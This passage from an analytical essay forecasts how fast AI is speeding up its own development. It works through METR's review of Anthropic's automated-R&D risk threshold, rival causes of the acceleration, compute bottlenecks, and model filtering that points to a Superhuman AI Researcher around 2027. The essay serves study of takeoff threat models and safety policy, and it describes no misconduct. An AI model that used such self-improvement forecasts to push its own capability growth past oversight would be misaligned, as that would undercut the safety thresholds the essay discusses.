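The estimate is also close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra describes the threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic had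 plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. After reading METR's assessment in November, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

The gap between 1.9 and 2 is only about a third of a standard error in METR's estimate. AECI can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on, so a policy that depends on this measurement needs a rule for results too close to the threshold to classify.

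### What the redactions conceal

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

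Outsiders can still examine the AECI trend, but they can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, so they have to decide how much to trust METR's judgement.

That judgement deserves some weight. Brinsa reports that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming a view it already held.

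METR also disclosed reasons for caution. It could lose future access if it criticised redactions, and one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. One Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. The evidence for faster progress on well-specified tasks is therefore fairly strong, but the 80 percent figure is an informed guess.

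### Separating AI from other causes

AI can't have caused much of the acceleration at first. With Greenblatt's constants, even if everyone at the company had had the 1.25x uplift that heavy users of Claude Code reported in September 2025, overall progress would have been only 1.09 times as fast. METR likewise thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

This makes the straight line since October 2025 slightly puzzling. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one throughout, and AI's share grew from very little to 80 percent, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. The pace may instead have risen during the year. dprkay suspects that it was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. Those rates differ by about 7 points a year, and the slope from six months of scores could easily be off by 5 points a year, so this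 is hard to test with AECI.

More training compute raises scores even if researchers work no faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. By a rough calculation, if 15 points correspond to a 13-fold increase in effective compute, training compute would have to grow 34-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold to add another 15 points a year by itself.

A single large training run could still have caused a jump. dprkay wonders whether METR's statement rules out such a jump or only a lasting change in the growth rate. Plotting each model's score against its training compute would help test this explanation. If compute explains Mythos's high score, models with less compute should fall back to the old trend.

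More computing power for experiments can speed up research without appearing in the size of any training run. If a company moved compute from other work into capabilities research, progress would speed up for a while, regardless of how much AI contributed. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

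**Hiring.** Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor. But hiring changes the pace only if a company hires faster than before. With the headcount exponent of 0.28 that Greenblatt's figures imply, doubling overall progress would take about 26 times as many researchers as on the old trend. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of only 1.5 to 2 a year. Hiring might explain part of the acceleration, especially if a few of the new people are exceptional, but ordinary headcount growth can't explain most of it.

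**New training methods** are a harder explanation to rule out. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment, the forum user nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 break in the ECI was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend broke in late 2025, and its slope also roughly doubled. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the earlier break, because they were not yet good enough. The later break might therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

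That would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, since OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier trend. It is a strong reason not to infer AI's contribution from the slope alone, but it doesn't show that the contribution was small, because a company can adopt a new method and automate its research in the same year.

The explanations for the acceleration imply different future rates of progress. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already uses so much of training compute that its share may not be able to double again. If growth in that share caused the acceleration, progress should slow once the share stops rising. If AI assistance caused it, progress should keep speeding up as the assistants improve, unless ideas get harder to find at least as quickly.

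Measurements from each stage of training could give an earlier answer. Expanding reinforcement learning would mainly improve results from that stage, whereas better research assistants should also help with pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. METR saw data on both stages, but its public report gives no acceleration figure for either.

Adding unreleased models to a series can make progress appear to accelerate if they are dated differently from older models. Suppose progress is steady at 15 points a year, and the company always releases a model three months after its staff start using it. If the modeller dates old models by public release and the newest by internal use, a year's progress appears to take nine months. The slope becomes 20 points a year, a false acceleration by a factor of 1.33. METR dated unreleased models by the day most employees got access.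 An analyst should date every other model in the series by employee access too, and should check whether the company tested early versions as often in the past.

| Possible cause | Data that would help separate it from AI assistance |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Training compute for each model, including its split between stages |
| More computing power for experiments | Monthly research compute, divided by purpose |
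| Hiring | Headcount and start dates for capabilities researchers |
| New training methods | Rate of improvement in pretraining and reinforcement learning separately |
| Different treatment of unreleased models | Dates of first internal use for every model |

Even with complete records, it would be hard to measure how much AI sped up progress. If AI helped researchers find a better training method, the records wouldn't show how long they would have taken to find it without AI.

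A company could run an experiment to test whether its models' help with research explains an acceleration in AI progress. It would give each new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, a month before the others and compare their progress. Because teams share code and findings, the comparison would probably underestimate the effect. It would also measure only the gain over the previous model, but a few rounds would show whether those gains were large enough to explain the acceleration.

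### Google DeepMind's faster releases

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. The remark doesn't show that progress has sped up, because AI's help could just be maintaining the old pace as improvements get harder to find. Faster releases aren't evidence of faster progress either, because a company can release models more often with smaller gains between them.

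A single outside score also can't show whether the rate of progress has changed. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon an ECI score of 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and wrote that Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. A proper comparison of Google with Anthropic would require both companies to publish the same index, date models by the same rule, and report their staff's uplift.

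### Benchmark saturation

All these comparisons become less reliable as AI approaches perfect scores. Epoch AI's mathematics index is based on a standard model of testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the AI's ability minus the question's difficulty. For N equally hard questions, the error in estimated ability is about

1 / √(N × p × (1 − p))

where p is the share the AI gets right. With 100 questions, the error is 0.2 at 50 percent correct, 0.46 at 95 percent and 1.0 at 99 percent. At 99 percent, the tester would need about 25 times as many questions to match the precision available at 50 percent.

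METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two, because its most concrete tests had begun to miss improvements in its models.

Replacing old benchmarks with harder ones restores precision but may hide a change in the pace of progress. dprkay suggests that indices may tend towards straight lines because people design new tests in response to AI progress, and companies train their models in response to the tests. If so, a straight line is weaker evidence of steady progress than it appears.

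On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on abilities relevant to AI research. These abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

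Tasks like these leave plenty of room for improvement and test whether gains extend beyond problems with checkable answers. But a score of zero reveals as little about a trend as a perfect score. Graders could instead rate each evaluation a model produces on a scale, which would show progress before the model produced a useful evaluation, although disagreements between graders would add noise.

A company can also avoid the benchmark ceiling by choosing a fixed level of capability and measuring how much training compute each new method needs to reach it. If that compute once halved every six months and now halves every three, software efficiency is improving twice as fast, even if the best models have saturated every benchmark. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted them.

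## Estimating the compute that automated AI research needs

Forecasts depend heavily on how much effective compute full automation requires. When Davidson lowered the median estimate from about 10^36 operations to about 10^31, the median date in his simulations came nearly ten years earlier. He also ranked this requirement first among the parameters that affect takeoff speed. Nobody can observe the requirement until a company trains an AI that meets it, but forecasters can estimate it earlier from how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

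### The effective FLOP gap

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The effective FLOP gap is the factor by which effective compute must grow to get from an AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to one that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was 10,000, though he thought it could be as low as 10 or as high as 100 million.

His evidence supported different estimates of the gap. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would take about 100,000 times as much training compute. Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. A 10 percent larger human brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add 120. An AI model ten times as large needs roughly 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be only a factor of 100.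 But this comparison treats intelligence as a single scale. AI can be much better at some tasks than at others, so it might automate the first 20 percent of tasks long before the rest.

Davidson also used the limits of AI at the time as evidence, redrawing every simulation in which it could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research. This ruled out many combinations of a wide gap and a low requirement for full automation, and the median gap fell from 10,000 to about 2,000.

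Rival gaps predict different amounts of automation from the same growth in effective compute. Suppose that AI can do 20 percent of tasks today, and that each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points. With the 1/(1 − f) rule for uplift, the predictions are:

| Gap | Automation gained per tenfold increase | After one tenfold increase | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 points | 60% (2.5x uplift) | 100% |
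| 10,000 | 20 points | 40% (1.7x) | 60% (2.5x) |
| 100 million | 10 points | 30% (1.4x) | 40% (1.7x) |

At 13-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 11 months. If uplift measurements have an error factor of 1.5, the predictions for gaps of 100 and 10,000 differ by two standard errors after about 15 months, which is six months before full automation if the gap is 100. Gaps of 10,000 and 100 million can be distinguished after about two and a half years, which is a year before full automation if the gap is 10,000.

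Davidson's percentages cover the whole economy, and he expects research to be easier to automate. AI that could do 20 percent of economic tasks might already do 40 percent of research tasks, so someone who applied his gap directly to AI research would overestimate how much of the gap the world had crossed.

The size of the gap also depends on the endpoint, so two people who agree about the automation velocity can still give very different estimates. In Kwa's model with 1/v at 2.6, going from 20 to 90 percent automation takes 11,000 times as much effective compute, close to Davidson's best guess, but going from 20 to 99 percent takes 5.7 million times as much.

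In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses AI's time horizon to infer how much research it can automate. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and estimates how much research work lies in tasks of each length from the times professionals took on 96 METR tasks. In the baseline, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work that humans still do.

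At that rate, going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes 4.3 doublings of the horizon. If the horizon doubles every 4 months and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, effective compute grows only about 40-fold over those doublings. Tadepalli's range for the distribution of task lengths gives 13-fold to 11,000-fold, whereas Kwa's range for the same increase in automation is about 1,000-fold to 240 million-fold. Tadepalli's figures are probably too low, because some short research tasks depend on taste and AI may fail at them for reasons unrelated to length.

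### How the August 2026 model sets the requirement

Lifland and colleagues use today's coding uplift and how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty to fix part of the curve that links AI capability to coding labour. The variation in difficulty determines whether automation comes gradually or nearly all at once. The user chooses whether the time horizon, revenue or the growth of uplift fixes the rest. With the time horizon or revenue, the user guesses the value that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and the model calculates the effective compute at which the trend reaches it. With uplift, the user specifies how quickly uplift minus 1 is doubling today, and the model uses the completed curve to calculate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder.

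A simplified version shows how this works. It uses Kwa's rule for uplift and a logistic curve that levels off at 105 percent, so that

f = 1.05 × p, where p/(1 − p) = (effective compute/E)^v

An uplift of 2x today means that f is 0.5 and p/(1 − p) is 0.91. When AI can do all coding, f is 1 and p/(1 − p) is 20, which is 22 times as high. Reaching that point therefore requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 22^(1/v). If uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months while effective compute grows 13-fold a year, 1/v is about 1.6, and automating all coding requires about 150 times today's effective compute.

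Each requirement also implies values for the other two trends. The following table assumes a horizon of 16 hours that doubles every 4 months, and revenue that grows sixfold for every 13-fold increase in effective compute:

| Requirement, relative to today | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Time horizon at the Automated Coder | Revenue at the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33x | 3.5 months | 1.6 working months | 12 times today's |
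| 150x | 5 months | 5.5 working months | 33 times today's |
| 3,000x | 8 months | 5 working years | 265 times today's |

A 5-month doubling time for uplift minus 1 is inconsistent with an Automated Coder needing a five-year horizon, unless the horizon starts to grow faster. The required horizon is also very sensitive to the doubling time, and each extra month of doubling time multiplies it by about 2.7. The adjusted Anthropic surveys give a doubling time of 3.5 months and Kokotajlo gives 5 months, so the required horizons differ by a factor of 4.5, although the dates differ by only seven months.

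### Three similar dates

Lifland and colleagues took the similar dates from all three sources as "a somewhat encouraging sign" that their forecasts were robust, and Kokotajlo described the answers as independent.

The measurements are partly independent because uplift comes from people's impressions and experiments, revenue from company accounts, and the time horizon from test results. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate their uplift, the revenue and time horizon figures don't change.

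However, all three sources use the same forecast of effective compute to turn a requirement into a date. If effective compute grew 4-fold a year instead of 13-fold, every wait would be 1.85 times as long and the dates would still agree. The trends also depend on the same recent models, so one unusually good model can raise uplift, revenue and the time horizon at once.

The thresholds for revenue and the time horizon are even less independent. They are guesses, so a forecaster who already expects an Automated Coder in 2028 may find the values that match that date plausible. The forecasters also influenced each other. Kokotajlo deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time and drew on a private estimate by Greenblatt for present uplift.

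Shared errors greatly reduce the value of agreement. If three dates have the same standard error s, and each pair of errors has a correlation of c, the standard error of their average is

s × √((1 + 2c)/3)

Suppose the error in each method's date has a standard deviation, s, of 24 months. The error in the average of the three dates then has a standard deviation of 14 months if the errors are independent, but 21 months if the correlation between them, c, is 0.7. Shared errors also make agreement more likely. The difference between two dates has a standard deviation of 34 months if the errors are independent and 19 months if c is 0.7, so similar dates could mean that the methods are accurate or that they are wrong in the same way.

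The forecasters made some allowance for this. Brendan Halstead's estimates from the model were a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He lowered these to 60 and 80 percent, partly to account for unknown problems. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model.

In a better test, three forecasters would each set the inputs for one source, without seeing the others' inputs or any dates. They would still need to agree on the growth of effective compute, so similar results would support the compute requirement more than the date.

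### Whether labour can replace experiments

Meeting the requirement would not guarantee much faster research if compute for experiments stayed scarce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort with the same kind of formula that the AI Futures Model uses for experiment throughput:

effort = [γ·K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

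Here K is research compute, L is labour, γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. The table holds compute fixed and sets γ to 0.5:

| Increase in labour | Strong substitution (σ = 2.58) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 | Weak substitution (σ = 0.5) |
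|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| 10x | 4.6x | 3.2x | 2.7x | 1.8x |
| 100x | 35x | 10x | 5.3x | 2.0x |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | No ceiling | 16x | 2x |

A 10x uplift makes research 4.6 times as fast with strong substitution and 1.8 times as fast with weak substitution. At a 2x uplift, the two predictions are too close to distinguish with existing measurements.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies chose between compute and labour. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The 27 yearly observations, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, imply a σ of 2.58, which indicates strong substitution.

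The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Experiments then get more expensive as training runs grow, even if each operation gets cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

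The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, that assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3. Assuming the wrong ratio would bias σ only if the true ratio changed over time.

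Whitfill and Wu argue that if σ is below 1, better software is unlikely to cause explosive progress by itself, because it would have to make further improvements so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could cause the explosion. They assume that the supply of experiments is fixed. If better software also lets researchers run the same experiment with less compute, labour and experiments can grow together. That does not help if experiments must get larger as models become more capable, so the dispute depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

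Historical data may never answer these questions, so Ho and Whitfill (2025) call for direct tests in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI. For example, a company could assign compute budgets to research teams at random, check whether algorithms that work at small scale also work at large scale, and measure how much of software progress comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill's rough calculation gives compute about two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. This divides the return on extra labour by about three, which puts it below the level needed for progress to accelerate.

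Automated AI researchers also need compute to run. Tadepalli models this limit and concludes that a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating with fixed compute and human staff, has two requirements. AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold up progress. It must also do its existing tasks with less and less compute, because otherwise the company has to spread the same number of AI workers over more tasks.

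In the baseline estimate, each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed. Both requirements hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the variance in the outcome. When the simulations are ranked by that rate, an explosion happens in none of the slowest fifth and in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

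Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, and including a shortage of either could only lower the share. The result is more useful as a reason to measure how quickly the compute needed to run AI on a fixed set of tasks is falling.

### Davidson's three stages

In November 2026, Davidson used METR's assessment of Anthropic to examine the feedback loop one link at a time. Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to quantify each link's strength. They multiply the strengths together, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

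Davidson concluded that the link between capability and research labour is much stronger than he had thought, because research labour at Anthropic had grown a lot while capability rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress. If Cotra's uplift of about 10x is right, and two years' progress is 30 ECI points, labour grew by about 8 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues got a similar 9 percent from a 4x uplift over 16 points.

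**From research labour to total effort.** Davidson made only a small update on this question. On 12 November, he wrote that the speed-up "rules out" the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Six days later, he wrote only that the speed-up counts against this view.

The weaker wording is justified. Under Greenblatt's split between software and training runs, an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x means that software research is about 2.05 times as fast, just above the 2x ceiling in the last column of the table. At 1.3x, near the low end of the plausible estimates, software research is only 1.45 times as fast, which is below the ceiling. Even a strong bottleneck could fit the data if Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments.

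Davidson thinks the link from total effort to capability is somewhat stronger than he had believed, because other factors probably made progress easier in late 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, historically, doubling research effort has doubled software efficiency, and that each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points. Research effort must therefore rise by about 15 percent per ECI point for the loop to sustain itself. Their estimate of 9 percent more labour per point gives a product of only 0.56, even if all the extra labour turns into research effort. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, the product falls to 0.31.

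Those figures are averages over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the current value may be higher. If uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months and the ECI rises by 15 points a year, labour grows by 5.5 percent per ECI point when uplift is 2x and by 10.5 percent when it is 20x. Growth of 15 percent per point would require a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 2 months with Greenblatt's exponent. The adjusted Anthropic surveys gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, but only for coding. The available surveys are therefore not enough to determine whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

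Davidson thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress, but he considers the question open and is less confident than the AI Futures Project. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it much faster.

### Why bottlenecks could appear later

Present data provide little test of Davidson's milder view, that a shortage of compute would cap research at several times today's pace. With σ at 0.8, the cap is 16 times today's pace, but a 10x labour uplift would make research 2.7 times as fast, close to the 3.2 times expected with no cap. With σ at 0.5, a 1 percent increase in labour adds 0.33 percent to research effort at an uplift of 2x but only 0.09 percent at 10x, so extrapolating from the early benefit would badly overestimate the later one.

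Progress may also depend on ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5x a year at the largest scales but only 1.5x at small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain might come from a few algorithms that work better at larger scale. If so, software progress could slow sharply once training compute stopped growing. But companies may have found such algorithms only because they were building larger models, and they would have reason to look for other kinds if compute were fixed.

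AI might also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose two processes each take half the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and even unlimited progress on that process could at most double the run's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress accelerates and then slows until AI can improve the other process too.

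Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Davidson, METR was not confident about this. Halstead allows for unidentified bottlenecks by giving each simulated takeoff a 25 percent chance of having to last at least six months.

These observables would help reveal a bottleneck before it stopped progress:

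| Possible bottleneck | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Too few experiments | Speed of software research at successive levels of researcher uplift | Uplift keeps rising but research speed levels off |
| Too few experiments | Share of research spending that goes to experiments | The share rises as AI labour becomes plentiful |
| Too little compute to run AI researchers | Compute needed to run AI on a fixed set of research tasks | The amount stops falling |
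| Algorithms that depend on scale | Software efficiency at several sizes of training run | Gains appear only in the largest runs |
| Parts of research that AI can't improve | Rate of improvement in each part of training | Gains become concentrated in a few parts |
| Shortage of good data | Efficiency gains with the training data held fixed | Most of the gain disappears |

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 percent, and it can't keep growing at that rate for much longer. Once it is large, running more AI researchers will leave noticeably less compute for their experiments.

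The most direct way to test how well labour and compute substitute for each other would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling AI labour is probably too small a change for that survey. With γ at 0.5, it speeds up research by 1.3x under weak substitution and 1.5x under strong substitution, and errors in the managers' guesses would easily hide that difference. The survey should also ask about ten times the labour, where the speedups would be 1.8x and 4.6x. Managers have less experience with such large changes, so a company could check their answers by giving a few teams ten times as much AI labour without any extra compute for experiments.

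## Updating a model on what was measured

Once someone has measured an observable, the modeller has to work out what the result implies for the forecast. Adjusting parameters by hand until the model matches would give one new date, but many combinations of parameters usually match, and they can imply very different futures. Filtering keeps all of them:

1. Draw a random value for every parameter from its range.
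2. Run the model with those values to get one simulated future, and repeat this thousands of times.
3. Keep the futures in which the observable matches the measurement to within its error, and discard the rest.
4. Read the new forecast, and the new distribution of each parameter, from the futures that remain.

### A thousand simulated futures

This invented example uses the simple uplift model, in which uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate and AI takes over coding at 20x. The modeller is unsure what coding uplift was a year ago and how quickly it has been growing. Each cell gives the uplift that the model predicts for today and the number of simulated futures, out of 1,000, with that combination:

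| Uplift a year ago | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5x (50 futures) | 3x (150) | 2x (300) |
| 2x | 9x (40) | 5x (120) | 3x (240) |
| 3x | 17x (10) | 9x (30) | 5x (60) |

Before any measurement, the median time to reach 20x uplift is 39 months. A study then finds that uplift today is 5x, with an error factor of 1.25, so the modeller keeps only the futures in which today's uplift is between 4x and 6.25x. The median time to 20x in the remaining 230 futures is 13.5 months. The share of futures with a 12-month doubling time falls from 60 percent to 26 percent.

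The remaining futures have the same uplift today but reached it at different rates. Those that started at 1.5x grew fast and have 9 months to go, while those that started at 3x grew slowly and have 27. Measuring today's uplift again would not separate the two groups, but a survey from a year ago would. If it showed 3x, only the 60 slow futures would remain, and the forecast would move back to 27 months.

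A strict cutoff is crude, because it counts a prediction of 4.1x fully and one of 3.9x not at all. The modeller can instead keep every future and weight it by how well it fits:

weight = exp(−z²/2), where z = ln(prediction/measurement) / ln(error factor)

In this example the weighted median is still 13.5 months. But if the study's error factor is really 2, futures that predict 3x count about three quarters as much as those that predict 5x, and the median becomes 27 months. Understating the error would make the forecast more than a year too early.

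### From METR's estimate to February 2027

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues used it to filter the AI Futures Model. METR had found a roughly twofold speed-up, with perhaps 80 percent of the increase due to AI. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x.

The exact figure depends slightly on the calculation. Starting from the 1.9x rise in the capabilities index gives 1.72x, as before. Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74x, and taking 80 percent of the increase from 1x to 2x gives 1.8x. METR's uncertainty matters much more. If the total speed-up is anywhere from 1.3x to 3x and AI's share is still 80 percent, the AI-driven part is between about 1.2x and 2.6x.

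In August, each forecaster produced a separate distribution from the model. Even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance that the acceleration would be at least 1.7x in November. Among futures that match 1.7x, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027, compared with Kokotajlo's August median of around the end of 2028.

The forecasters now expect this milestone at some point in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They did not simply adopt the February date. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

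Filtering also changed what the model implies about present AI. In the median surviving future, AI's research taste in September 2026 already matched that of a median human researcher. A rough calculation suggests why good taste is so common among the surviving futures. It uses the throughput formula and the two ceilings compared earlier, along with Greenblatt's split between software and training runs. If only coding improved, coding labour would have to multiply by about 46 to 63 to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The median run reaches the Automated Coder at only 32x, so a future that matches METR's figure before reaching that milestone usually needs good taste as well.

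That is a new, testable prediction. P-Zero's early results support it for research tasks with checkable answers. METR's recent trial, in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, is evidence against it for tasks that need more judgement.

### Why the May figure matters

When Lifland and colleagues also required an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because futures that match only the November figure typically grow faster than the two figures together imply.

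The quantity to compare is the acceleration minus 1. If it rose from 0.05 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled every 1.6 months, and at that rate AI-driven acceleration would reach 3x about two and a half months after November. If it was 0.2 in May, it doubled every 3.3 months, and acceleration would reach 3x about five months after November. Estimating the growth rate therefore requires the May figure as well as the November one.

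The slope is sensitive to small errors in the earlier figure. The doubling time is 2.1 months if the true value in May was 1.1x, and 4.9 months if it was 1.3x. Nobody can measure AI's contribution to overall progress that precisely. A future assessment would be more useful if it used the same method to estimate the value at several dates than if it slightly improved the estimate for one.

### Simpler extrapolations

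Lifland and colleagues also forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher without the full model:

| Method | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend research taste at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes parameter uncertainty | Assumes that automation brings no further acceleration |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
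| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Leaves out the speed-up from automation |
| Extend staff-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate, and growth may be faster than exponential |

The two dates for uplift per ECI point again show how much the starting value matters. The December date is based on staff reports of their uplift over the past year. The July date is based on the assumption that AI contributed nothing meaningful twelve months ago, so the whole rise falls within one year and the trend is steeper.

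The forecasters also used Davidson's toy model, which gives superintelligence in about a year. That implies a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The model assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating, which is one of the main points in dispute.

These dates are all later than the filtered model's, by five months to well over a year. Part of the gap is reasonable, because the full model includes AI speeding up its own development and most of the extrapolations don't. The rest comes from AI's high research taste in the surviving futures. Someone who doubts that AI already has the taste of a median researcher should therefore give more weight to the later dates.

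### When the model gave the result less than 4 percent

An observation this unlikely has three possible explanations. The model may be sound and the true parameter values unusual, the model may leave something out, or the measurement may be wrong. Filtering considers only unusual parameter values. These invented figures show how much that can matter:

| Explanation | Probability before the result | Chance of a reading of at least 1.7x | Probability after |
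|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, unusual parameters | 80% | 4% | 24% |
| Model leaves out something that speeds up progress | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| Measurement is much too high | 10% | 50% | 38% |

A modeller who began with 80 percent confidence in the model should now think it more likely wrong than right. The filtered forecast applies only to the top row.

Part of the surprise also came from using an August forecast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, but Anthropic had put it at 1.5x or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. A forecaster who had updated on that document would have found METR's estimate less surprising.

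Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the model's parameter values and its structure. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AIs that are close to the Automated Coder. They called the analysis "highly preliminary".

Kwa's model is also hard to reconcile with the figure. With Greenblatt's split, overall progress at 1.7 times its old pace means that software research is about 2.05 times as fast. Even with α at 0.35, the highest value in Kwa's ranges, this requires a researcher uplift of 7.8x, or 87 percent automation. Kwa's range for January 2026 stopped at 50 percent. Getting from 50 to 87 percent in ten months, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, requires a 1/v of 1.1, well below Kwa's minimum of 1.5. If effective compute grew a third faster than that on average, 1/v would be about 1.5, at the edge of the range. Kwa's model has no separate parameter for taste,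 so the mismatch is not just a result of how the AI Futures Model handles taste. Either automation rises faster with effective compute than both sets of modellers thought, or AI's contribution is smaller than 1.7x.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the researcher uplift is smaller. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. With Greenblatt's constants, twice the usual experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The researcher uplift needed to explain a total speed-up of 1.9x would then fall from 4.7x to 2.7x.

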